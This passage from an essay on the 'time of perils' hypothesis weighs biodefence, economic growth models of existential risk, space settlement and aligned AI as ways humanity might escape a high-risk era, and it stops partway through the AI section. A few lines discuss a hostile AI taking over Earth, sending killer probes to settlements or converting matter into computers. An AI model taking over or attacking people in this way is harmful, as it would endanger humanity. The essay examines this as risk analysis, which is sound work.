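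Mature technology might solve this problem as well. A large asteroid would probably take years to arrive, and anyone with good telescopes and a deflector of their own could push it back. Defence might succeed if several independent powers had deflectors, but if only one did, everyone else's safety would depend on that power's restraint.

People could also prepare for impacts without relying on deflection. The shelters and artificially lit farms that would protect them from a volcanic winter would help them survive most impacts, and couldn't be used to attack an enemy. Thorstad's example shows that a protective technology can add to risk, but not that most do.

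### Defences that are hard to turn into weapons

Biology is a more important test, since engineered pandemics account for far more of Ord's total. *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (Blog of the APA, 2025) warns that tools for editing and making genes are becoming more widely accessible, and that almost no country regulates biological threats adequately.

Defenders could try to develop a vaccine or drug for every possible pathogen. But to prepare for an attack in detail, researchers have to learn how it would work, and that knowledge may leak. Medicine may also come too late, since viruses can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or antivirals, as a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) points out.

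Shulman, in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), proposes defences that work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. The first is sequencing, or reading the genetic material in a sample. Machines in sewers, hospitals and airports could sequence everything they collected and flag any unfamiliar sequence that was becoming more common. The GCSP paper says that this method can reliably detect every biological threat that spreads exponentially. Once people detected a threat, they could test everyone and isolate the infected. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing early in the Covid pandemic found that 3% of people had the virus. The figure fell to 0.3% ten days later, and then to zero.

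Shulman's other defence is physical. Filters, sterilisation and protective suits keep pathogens out whatever their genes are. The setup reverses a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest-security kind, so that the clean air is inside and the pathogens are outside. A designer can change how deadly a virus is or how long it goes without causing symptoms, but the virus still has to reach a person's body. This is a good reason to think that defence could beat attack in biology even if it doesn't in other fields.

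Both defences carry some dual-use risk. Cheaper sequencing speeds up biotechnology in general, including the dangerous kinds. Better protective equipment might encourage weapons programmes, because the people who run them would worry less about accidents. Shulman acknowledges both problems but thinks the risk is fairly low compared with that of defences that require a detailed understanding of every possible attack. He considers it plausible, but not guaranteed, that biotechnology will overwhelmingly favour the defender in the long run.

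Cost is a bigger obstacle. BSL-4 space cost about $700 to $1,200 per square foot when Shulman wrote. At $1,000, giving eight billion people 100 square feet each would cost $800 trillion, or roughly seven years of the world's output. Mass production would make it several times cheaper, but farms and workplaces would need protection too. Shulman guesses that with years of warning, some rich countries could manage it by mobilising on the scale of the Second World War. Whether they would pay for it without a warning depends on wealth and politics.

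But preventing extinction is much cheaper than protecting everyone. At the same price, the space for a million people would cost $100 billion. They would also need food and power, and they would have to be inside before the pathogen reached them. Such refuges would not protect the billions outside, but they could greatly reduce the existential risk from a pandemic, and a single large country could afford them.

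Recent evidence suggests that organisation is often what is missing. An April 2026 workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) says that the technologies for strong biological deterrence and defence are "now largely available". But nobody has yet combined them into a layered system in which one defence backs up another. Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, is at a similar stage. *Lighting The Way*, a Pandora Report commentary on a plan for its use, says that hospitals will need carefully designed, installed and maintained systems before they can rely on it.

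Even perfect biological defences would leave most of the existential risk Ord estimates, mainly from AI. A mature civilisation is only as safe as its weakest defence, so success in biology can't show that technology generally favours defenders.

### Clancy's model of science and biological danger

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) tries to estimate whether people should want science to go faster if it brings both the danger and the defences. The economist Matt Clancy, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the benefits of one year of science with the harm from engineered pandemics that it brings closer. He uses "time of perils" for this biological danger alone.

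In the model, the perilous period starts when scientific advances let small groups make far deadlier viruses. From then on, everyone has an extra chance, d, of dying each year. Pausing science for one year delays the start of the period by a year.

Clancy first works through a simple case in which a parent cares about a child and a grandchild, whose lives are each worth U. A year of science adds one dangerous year. If the child dies in it, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2dU. The same year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when:

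2dU = (0.125% + 0.261%)U

This gives a break-even risk of about 0.2% a year, or 0.12% in Clancy's preferred, more detailed model. The forecasts he relies on imply that d is actually between 0.002% and 0.04%, so the benefits of science outweigh its harms by a wide margin if we ignore the possibility of human extinction.

The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run risks. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term forecasting, and the rest were experts in particular fields. Clancy worked out the annual risk they expected of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity:

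| Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The experts' forecast looks like a time of perils, with risk rising and then falling sevenfold. But Clancy calls the evidence weak, because most of the changes are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because the forecasters gave the total chance of a pandemic by 2050 and by 2100 and may have added too little for the years after 2050. Even a sevenfold fall is far smaller than the 2,000-fold fall needed to take risk from 20% to 0.01% per century.

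The possibility of extinction changes the result. The experts' forecasts of extinction risk are about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, slower science is better in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. Even a pessimist who expects risk to stay at 20% per century would value the future at 400 years. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold would be much higher, at about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion. The future would be worth that much only if risk fell below 1% per century or later centuries were worth more than ours.

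When the danger starts also matters. Clancy tests one case in which the danger arrives immediately unless science pauses immediately, and another in which it is already too late to stop the danger. In the second case, a pause gives up the benefits of science without avoiding any danger.

In the basic model, the extra risk continues every year once it starts, with no specified end, although Clancy gives less weight to distant years because past trends may no longer hold by then. If science eventually produces defences that end the danger, a one-year pause would delay both the start and the end of the dangerous period by a year, leaving its length unchanged. A lasting increase in the speed of science would shorten that period, which is the case for "racing to safety" that Clancy discusses.

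If the defences come from somewhere else, faster science could be harmful. Clancy gives the example of AI developers who work largely outside the universities and find a way to neutralise biological weapons. Faster academic biology would then bring the danger sooner but not the defences, and more people could die before the defences arrived. For this kind of reason, Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful research would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

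## Whether richer societies would buy enough safety

People may become more willing to pay for refuges and germ-proof buildings as they grow richer. Economists have described a similar change for pollution. People in poor countries may accept dirty air because they badly need what the factories make. As they get richer, they need extra goods less and care more about their health, so they start paying for cleaner air. Pollution therefore rises with income, peaks and then falls. Economists call this the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality.

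In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk. He suggested that people may now be rich enough to build things that could destroy them, but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The people in his model discount the future by about 2% a year, so the argument doesn't require voters to become longtermists. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, though he doubts that it succeeds.

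### How growing richer could lower risk

In Aschenbrenner's model, some people produce consumption goods and others produce safety goods, such as laboratory protection and locks that prevent accidental use of nuclear weapons. In the simplified form that *High risk, low reward* gives, the main equations are:

C = A^α L_c

H = B^α L_h

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β)

C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods. A and B are the levels of technology in the two sectors, and L_c and L_h are the numbers of workers. α determines how strongly technology raises output. In the last equation, δ is the existential risk per year and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall level. The exponent ε determines how strongly consumption raises risk, and β determines how strongly safety goods lower it.

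In Aschenbrenner's main simulation, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If consumption and safety output both double, risk rises by about 7%, since 2^(0.4 − 0.3) ≈ 1.07. If consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, risk falls by about 13%.

Risk rises at first because people put little of their growing wealth into safety. In the simulation, about 95% of today's workers produce consumption goods. The consumption and safety sectors both grow, and since ε is larger than β, risk grows with them.

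How quickly people's priorities then change depends on another number, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, as in the simulation, an extra dollar adds only an eighth as much to people's welfare once their consumption has quadrupled. Staying alive also becomes worth more. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000 would value it at $800,000 if their consumption rose to $80,000.

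A richer society therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe and gives up less by guarding against one. It moves workers, and later scientists, into safety work. Eventually safety output grows fast enough to outweigh the growth in consumption, and risk starts to fall. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could.

### Whether safety can keep up

The outcome depends on how ε compares with β. Aschenbrenner distinguishes three main cases:

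| Effect of consumption and safety on risk | If the share of work going to safety never changes | If society chooses the best share at each time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is stronger (ε below β) | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero |
| Consumption is somewhat stronger (ε above β) | Risk rises without limit | Risk can rise and then fall towards zero, if γ is above 1 |
| Consumption is much stronger (ε far above β) | Risk rises without limit | Catastrophe is unavoidable |

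In the last case, even putting everyone to work on safety isn't enough. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year, and the extra researchers let safety output per person grow by 0.5% a year, the low end of the range Aschenbrenner takes from earlier research. If ε is 0.75 and β is 0.4, the growing size of the economy raises risk by 0.35% a year, and the growth in safety output per person lowers it by only 0.2%. People could make up the difference only by consuming less and less.

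Aschenbrenner thinks we are probably in the middle case. Over the past century, the world economy and the danger from technology grew many times over, and people began to spend more than almost nothing on preventing existential catastrophes. If risk rose even though the share spent on safety was rising, ε is probably larger than β. But he found no good data on safety spending, and he calls the third case "surprisingly possible".

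Estimates of γ are better, and most are above 1. This matters because in the middle case, if γ is 1 or less, people never shift to safety quickly enough and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

### When technology is the danger

Thorstad objects that most pessimists don't blame consumption for existential risk. They worry mainly about AI and engineered pandemics, and those dangers grow with technical knowledge. If everyone stopped buying the products of genetic engineering, the published methods for altering a virus would still exist. Thorstad sees no reason to expect the same result if technology replaced consumption in the risk equation, because technology is an input to production and consumption is an output. Technology is also used in both sectors, so a society can't reduce the danger just by moving people from one to the other.

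The economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology raise risk directly:

C = Ax

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by the maximum people could consume with it, and x is the fraction of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The exponent α now measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly risk responds to x.

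Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, as in the paper's simulation. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls to a half and risk falls by half. At first the best policy is to consume everything, so risk rises as technology advances. After a certain point, the best policy is to give up a growing share of possible consumption, and risk falls. As in the earlier model's middle case, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1.

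The authors say in a footnote that they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It does answer the complaint about consumption, since a Kuznets curve can appear even if every advance makes the world more dangerous by default. But they had to assume that β is larger than α, which means that people can always lower risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If that is false, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. The assumption is plausible for engineered pandemics, because physical barriers can protect people, but much less plausible for an invention that anyone could use to destroy a city and that nobody could defend against.

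Thorstad's other technical objection is that safety research can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. The new model doesn't address this objection, because it assumes that every sacrifice for safety reduces risk. It also has only one sequence of inventions, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results don't cover a society that gets dangerous inventions sooner without also getting protective ones sooner.

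### Whether faster growth would help

If wealth brings safety, faster growth might bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider a world where risk depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level on its way to a safer one, and faster progress means less time at each. If a level carries a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 10% over 50 years and about 5% over 25.

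Faster progress may make the next decade more dangerous and still improve the chance of long-term survival. In this model, it can't lower that chance. Going faster helps if risk eventually falls fast enough for survival to be possible, and otherwise a catastrophe is coming anyway. Stopping progress permanently leads to catastrophe, because even a small yearly risk eventually causes one if it never falls. In the paper's example, a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

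Faster growth helps more under good policy, because richer people spend more on safety and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to protect it. The effect is small in one simulation, where a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises humanity's chance of lasting survival from 65% to about 65.7%. In Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation, doubling population growth for 30 years raised the chance from 19.3% to 20.8%, while a temporary boom that left the economy no larger in the long run lowered the chance by 0.17 percentage points.

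These results don't support opposing regulation, since growth helps largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. If policy doesn't respond to growth, faster progress can be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule. Humanity may survive if technology advances slowly enough for protection to outpace it, but if technology advances faster, the danger falls too slowly and a catastrophe becomes certain.

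Speed itself may also be dangerous if the risk is a transition risk. Doubling the pace of discovery halves the time a given set of discoveries takes, so the total risk stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, but it doubles if the yearly risk quadruples.

Safety policy can offset some of this. With the simulation's values, once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief speedup lowers the total risk unless doubling the pace would multiply the yearly risk by more than 32. But a threshold this high depends on protection that covers many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new pathogens. That testing costs about the same whether ten laboratories or a hundred are doing risky work, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk and that other plausible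 models would probably give different results.

The economist Charles Jones's models of risky technology and AI fit this description better. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, each step in those models carries a fixed risk however quickly people take it. If γ is above 1, people should stop at some level of technology, because further gains in consumption aren't worth the risk of another step. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, notes an important exception in its summary of Jones's work on AI: people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer.

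Jones's argument, like the Kuznets curve, starts from the fact that extra consumption matters less to the rich. In his models, this leads people to refuse new dangers, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's it leads them to pay for protection. Refusing new technology would end the danger only if existing technology were already safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make this point in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, against models in which zero growth is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

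A reader in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought that the case for faster growth would fail if the peak of the risk curve were high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. Faster growth could still be right despite a high peak, since humanity would have to get past the peak anyway if development continued. But the same reader also suggested spending a larger share on safety while growth continues at its present rate, which would both lower the peak and shorten the dangerous period. Nothing in the growth models counts against this option, and it doesn't require settling whether faster growth is safe.

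### Who would pay

Aschenbrenner's curve shows what happens if society divides its resources optimally, given how much people care about the future. Thorstad doubts that real societies would do this. Protection against human extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains $5 billion, so it has no selfish reason to pay for it alone. Short election cycles and ordinary biases add to the problem.

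Existential risk resembles carbon dioxide pollution more than factory smoke. Smoke harms mainly people nearby, who can demand that their own government clean it up. The harm from carbon dioxide is spread over the whole world, and every country would prefer that others cut their emissions. Thorstad grants that growing wealth may prevent warming of 10 to 20°C, but says that few people expect it to prevent serious environmental harm.

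The later paper acknowledges that its model doesn't remove this objection, but the model can give a rough idea of how much the objection matters. In the paper's simulation, a single planner acts for the whole world, risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. If instead twenty equal countries each caused a twentieth of the risk and set policy with only their own people in mind, with the other numbers unchanged, risk would start to fall about 135 years from now and the chance of survival would drop to about 2%. With five such countries, the chance of survival would be about 25%.

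In this example, selfish countries eventually buy safety because their own people's lives become valuable enough to justify the expense. But technology keeps raising the risk while they wait. Cooperation between a few major powers could therefore improve the chance of survival far more than a decade of extra growth.

Rivalry between countries may be harder to overcome than reluctance to pay for safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread on Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Wealth may make this worse, because a rich country has more to lose from defeat as well as from extinction, and it can afford more weapons. If leaders think falling behind is the greater danger, they may spend their growing safety budget on the arms race.

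Some signs suggest that people buy more safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a possible example. But these energy sources also reduce local smog and dependence on imported fuel, so the spending is weak evidence that people would pay for protection whose only benefit is a lower chance of extinction.

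Other evidence suggests that a lack of wealth isn't the main obstacle. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. This is a relative reduction of at least 5%, for about 0.06% of the world's consumption over the decade. If the estimate is right, the world can already afford much more safety than it buys. Further growth would make such spending even more worthwhile, but governments are already passing up a good bargain. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they judge the world's current work on AI safety and alignment to be far too small for the risk.

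### How late the curve might bend

Aschenbrenner says that his curve may take "hundreds or even thousands of years" to play out. Over the few centuries around the present, risk would probably appear to rise, so history can't yet confirm or refute the prediction. The 2024 simulation puts the peak earlier, about 25 years from now, but that date isn't a forecast. The authors chose some of the values, including those that set the date, to make the illustration clear.

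A late peak in risk matters most to people who think the risk is high. Both simulations set today's risk at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% per century. Doubling the risk at every date would square the chance of survival, lowering it to 42% in the 2024 simulation but to less than 4% in Aschenbrenner's earlier one, where the danger lasts much longer.

Risk also falls slowly after the peak. In the 2024 simulation, it eventually declines by about 0.4% a year, so halving takes around 170 years. By the model's formula, risk would reach 1% per century about 700 years from now. After a thousand years of 2% growth, people could consume nearly 500 million times as much as today, and risk would still be about 0.3% per century. Risk would keep falling only while growth continued, and 2% growth can't continue forever.

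Risk falls faster under other assumptions, but with 2% growth and γ at 1.5, its long-run decline can't exceed 1% a year, however effective safety spending is. If AI raised growth tenfold, a fall that would have taken 700 years might take about 70, provided the danger came from the technology people had and not from how fast they acquired it. People would also have to be willing to keep paying for safety. In the simulation, a century after risk starts to fall, they are giving up about 70% of what they could consume. They would still consume more than three times as much as people do today, but no government has asked for a sacrifice of that size in peacetime.

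Delay reduces the value of acting now but doesn't eliminate it. In the 2024 simulation, a 10% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of lasting survival by about one percentage point. With the twenty uncoordinated countries, the same cut raises it by less than a tenth of a point, because humanity would probably die out in a later century anyway.

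## Whether settling space would protect humanity

Spending on safety protects humanity only if enough people agree to pay for it. Settling space might help even if governments never cooperate, because people living elsewhere would survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth. *High risk, low reward* notes that Sagan and Elon Musk have both given this as a reason for settling space.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, points out that life on Earth forms a single biosphere, and that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". He cites a traditional estimate that a large asteroid has a one in 100 million chance per year of wiping out humanity. At that rate, humanity would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving another billion years if it stayed on Earth without any defence against asteroids.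 But the same rate is only one in a million per century, as low as Shulman's estimate for a robust future.

The argument is about whether humankind would survive a catastrophe, even one that killed most people. If everyone on Earth died but a million people on Mars lived, humanity might still recover. Some critics object when advocates of settlement refer to humankind as "we", a usage Ćirković defends in *We the Living* (2026).

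### The arithmetic of separate settlements

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the reasoning that a catastrophe ends humanity only if it reaches every "pocket" of people, and that settling space creates pockets that can die out separately.

Suppose there are k settlements, and each has a chance p of being destroyed in a given century, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them are destroyed in the same century is p^k. If p is 20%, this is 4% for two settlements and about one in ten million for ten. With ten settlements, humanity would last almost a billion years on average, even if each were as dangerous as pessimists think Earth is now.

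This only works if the survivors resettle the places that were lost. Without resettlement, the last of the ten settlements would die out after about fourteen centuries on average, compared with five for a single planet.

The settlements must also fail independently. Let c be the chance per century of a catastrophe that hits all of them at once. The total risk is then:

c + (1 − c)p^k

| Settlements | No shared risk | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 10% |
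|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 1.03% | 10.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

However many settlements there are, the total risk can't fall below c, the risk they all share. Unless c is tiny, adding more settlements after the first few makes almost no difference. If c is 1% per century, humanity would last about a hundred centuries on average, whether it had ten settlements or ten thousand.

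### Which dangers would stop at one planet

Thorstad accepts that settlement could greatly reduce natural risks, since asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. He thinks it might also help with climate change. But even if settlement removed all the natural, climate and nuclear risk in Ord's estimates, total risk would fall by only about an eightieth.

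Most of the remaining risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" could hold out against a machine that had taken over Earth. He also thinks that people who had designed a pathogen to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to nearby planets.

Gottlieb is more convincing about AI than about pathogens. He notes that the Mariner 7 probe took 128 days to reach Mars in 1969. On a trip that long, infected passengers would probably fall ill before they arrived, unless the disease stayed hidden for months. The settlers would already live in sealed buildings and could quarantine newcomers. An attacker could get around these obstacles, but only by planning for Mars specifically, so a settlement might well survive an accidental release or an attack aimed only at Earth.

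Even if settlement stopped every danger except AI, including engineered pandemics, Ord's estimate for AI would leave a shared risk of one in ten this century. That risk might disappear once people had built advanced AI safely, but not because of settlement.

Ord himself thinks that settling other planets would not be enough. Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) quotes him as saying that the risks from war, disease and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, while those from unaligned AI and vacuum collapse are "almost completely correlated". Vacuum collapse, or vacuum decay, is a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

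### How long settlement would take

A settlement is self-sustaining if it could carry on after ships from Earth stopped coming. It would have to make its own air, food, power, medicines, computer chips and spare parts, and have enough people to do all this work. To protect humanity over the long run, it would also have to be able to resettle other places.

Gottlieb cites a 2019 estimate by Cannon and Britt that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years to build. He uses food as a minimal test, so full independence could take much longer. Christopher Lankhof is more hopeful. In his 2022 essay *Security among the stars*, he argues that settlement may be nearer than people assume and, if done right, could reduce the risk of extinction at a manageable cost.

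A settlement could be useful before it was fully independent. A commenter on Rendall's post suggested that it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or pandemic on Earth and then send people back. But a refuge on Earth could serve the same purpose, probably for less money. Gottlieb puts the cost of reaching orbit on the Space Shuttle at $54,500 per kilogram and says SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut launch costs by a factor of 20. At a twentieth of the Shuttle's price, lifting one tonne for each of a million settlers into low Earth orbit would cost about $2.7 trillion. Germ-proof space for a million people on Earth would cost $100 billion at the price Shulman gave. If SpaceX reached its target of $10 per kilogram for Starship, the launch would cost only $10 billion, but a settler on Mars would need far more than a tonne.

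The cost of settling space matters less if the money would not otherwise go to safety. Gottlieb reports Ord's point that space settlement inspires people, so it may attract new funding and even increase the total spent on reducing existential risk.

Settling other stars would put much more distance between settlements. As Thorstad explains, Ćirković thinks that people spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from another system. Suppose hostile machines left Earth for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, at a tenth of the speed of light. They would take about 42 years to get there, and a radio warning sent as they left would arrive about 38 years before them. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the warning would arrive only about two weeks before them.

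Thorstad objects that this protection is many millennia away. If it took 3,000 years and the risk stayed at 20% per century until then, humanity would have about a one in 800 chance of surviving that long. Even if risk then fell to one in a million per century, a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth about 31 centuries like ours, compared with about 16,000 if risk fell after two centuries. If protection took 5,000 years, the cut would be worth less than half a century. Settling the stars may therefore come too late to justify reducing existential risk today, even if it is a good way to survive for a billion years.

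### Rendall's hermit settlements

Rendall accepts that most settlements might be vulnerable, but he argues that only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. A hostile AI can spread by radio only if someone receives the signal. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction. They might refuse all contact and use AI to keep dangerous signals out. Others might give up modern technology.

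One reader replied that a hostile AI wouldn't need a receiver, because it could send a killer probe, which would be much easier than sending a colony. The reader also thought settlement beyond the solar system was extremely far off. Rendall conceded this and relied instead on a smaller number of settlements, perhaps ten, within the solar system. He thought anyone who hunted down the isolated settlements would have "a strange set of motives", and that the settlers could prepare if they saw the attack coming.

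His critic replied that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that settlements there would be much more fragile than Earth. The critic added that an AI with the goal of turning all available matter into computers would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as to attack a remote island on Earth.

Rendall's smaller proposal weakens the timing objection, because people could settle the solar system much sooner than the stars. He also rightly says that humanity isn't certain to perish first. But nearer settlements lose most of the protection that distance gives. Settlers also couldn't return to a pre-industrial way of life, because nobody can breathe on Mars or Pluto without machines.

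Hermit settlements would probably not fail independently either. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of holding out against a hostile AI, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived. But an AI that found a way through one settlement's defences could try it on the others, so the real chance would probably be much lower.

The settlements would also have to exist before the AI did. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, and a large colony on Mars would take at least a century to build. Hermit settlements could protect humanity from a hostile AI built centuries from now, but not from one built this century, which accounts for most of Ord's estimate of existential risk for the century.

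### New wars and new weapons

Some writers think settling space would make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that it could well exterminate humanity. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, he concludes that people should not settle space at all, or should at least wait several centuries while they improve their habits.

Deudney's work inspired the philosopher Émile Torres to write a 2018 article on the same danger. Torres expects settlers on different worlds to develop into different species, each with its own politics and religion. No common government could keep the peace between them, so they would live in constant fear and often fight. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that the longer humanity delays colonising space, "the better".

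The lack of a common government is a bigger problem between stars than between planets. Gottlieb cites Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggests that a government can rule places that a one-way message takes up to about three months to reach. A message can reach Mars well within that time, but even a radio message would take 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

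Ćirković replies to Torres that war between stars would hardly ever make sense, because defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and attackers who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. He also rejects the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, arguing that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as is contained in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. He adds that humanity may split into very different species even if it stays on Earth, where enemies could reach each other much more easily.

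The National Space Society's *Critique of A City on Mars* similarly argues against Deudney that settlement would put time and distance between people again and make rapid destruction harder. These replies are persuasive about settling other stars but much less so about settling the solar system, where Ćirković himself calls communication delays "rather trivial". In a passage that Rendall quotes, Deudney warns that powerful laser beams might cross the inner solar system in about the time ballistic missiles take to reach their targets on Earth. Settlers who mined asteroids might also learn to steer them, which would give them the same dangerous power as a country that could deflect asteroids.

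Rendall thinks distance would remove reasons for war as well as opportunities. He says Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other because they presumably have little to do with each other. This is reassuring about isolated settlements, but less so about a young colony that depends on Earth for machinery, since the two would have plenty to quarrel about. The settlements that people could build soon enough to help with today's risk would be the ones most exposed to war.

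### More stars, more places for a catastrophe to start

A 2025 forum post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some catastrophes might be able to spread through a whole galaxy. Its examples include vacuum decay, self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. If thousands of independent star systems could each start such a catastrophe, one almost certainly would eventually, unless a very effective system of government prevented it.

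The earlier arithmetic treated the shared risk as fixed. Now suppose that each settlement has a chance q per century of starting a catastrophe that destroys all of them. The total risk becomes:

1 − (1 − q)^k × (1 − p^k)

If p is 20% and q is one in 10,000, the results are:

| Settlements | Total risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

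Risk falls steeply at first, reaches its lowest point at six settlements and then rises. The safest number would be different with other values, but if q is above zero, adding settlements beyond some number always increases the risk. For 10,000 settlements to keep the total risk to one in a million per century, each could have at most about a one in ten billion chance of starting such a catastrophe.

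One reply is that q may be zero, because it depends on unsettled physics. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. Ćirković dismisses as pure speculation even the claim that the vacuum is unstable enough to decay. *Destroying the universe* argues that even arbitrarily powerful technology seems unable to trigger the decay reliably. Packing matter together, for example, would make the vacuum more stable. But a method that almost never worked could still be dangerous if people in thousands of star systems kept trying it.

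Self-replicating machines are more clearly possible, but people might be able to defend against them. One reader of Rendall's post argued that attackers will always have the advantage in the end, such as with lasers that no planet could see coming. Another replied that lasers are hard to aim over long distances and that a small mirror could protect a target. The second reader cited an estimate that lasers work only up to about one light-second against anything able to react, which is less than the distance from Earth to the Moon. Defenders in other systems could also build self-replicating machines of their own. If defence is this strong, the argument from numbers applies only to catastrophes that nobody can stop, such as vacuum decay.

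Settlers could also take a government with them. AI systems on every ship might watch for forbidden experiments and stop them without waiting years for instructions from Earth. That would lower q, but it would also make the settlements less independent, since a fault in the monitoring system could affect all of them at once.

None of this is a reason to avoid the first few settlements, because the danger grows only with the number of independent star systems. A cautious civilisation could stop at six systems, but it would have to prevent all its descendants from settling more.

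## Whether aligned AI would end the danger

To stop at six star systems, a civilisation would need someone to enforce the limit for millions of years. No human institution has lasted anywhere near that long, but some longtermists think that one built on advanced AI could. It could also enforce bans on engineered pathogens, nuclear war and dangerous AI. AI is the largest source of risk in Ord's estimates, but on this view it could also bring the time of perils to an end. The argument has four steps:

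1. AI far more capable than people arrives soon, or within a few centuries at most.
2. The AI is aligned.
3. The AI, or whoever controls it, can suppress every other serious danger everywhere.
4. This arrangement lasts for as long as the future that longtermists hope for.

If all four steps hold, risk falls early, falls far and stays low. Neither wealth nor space settlement seems able to achieve that alone.

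### How AI could keep the peace

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual task. Bostrom also imagines a singleton run by a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it would only guarantee security and enforce a few other basic conditions.

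All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could act as the single planner in the earlier growth model, where humanity had a far better chance of survival than it did with twenty selfish countries. It could also end arms races, which wealth may only make worse.

Bostrom adds that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. Rendall's hermit settlements would therefore undermine a singleton, because the isolation that protects them from a bad power would also let them secretly build weapons under a good one.

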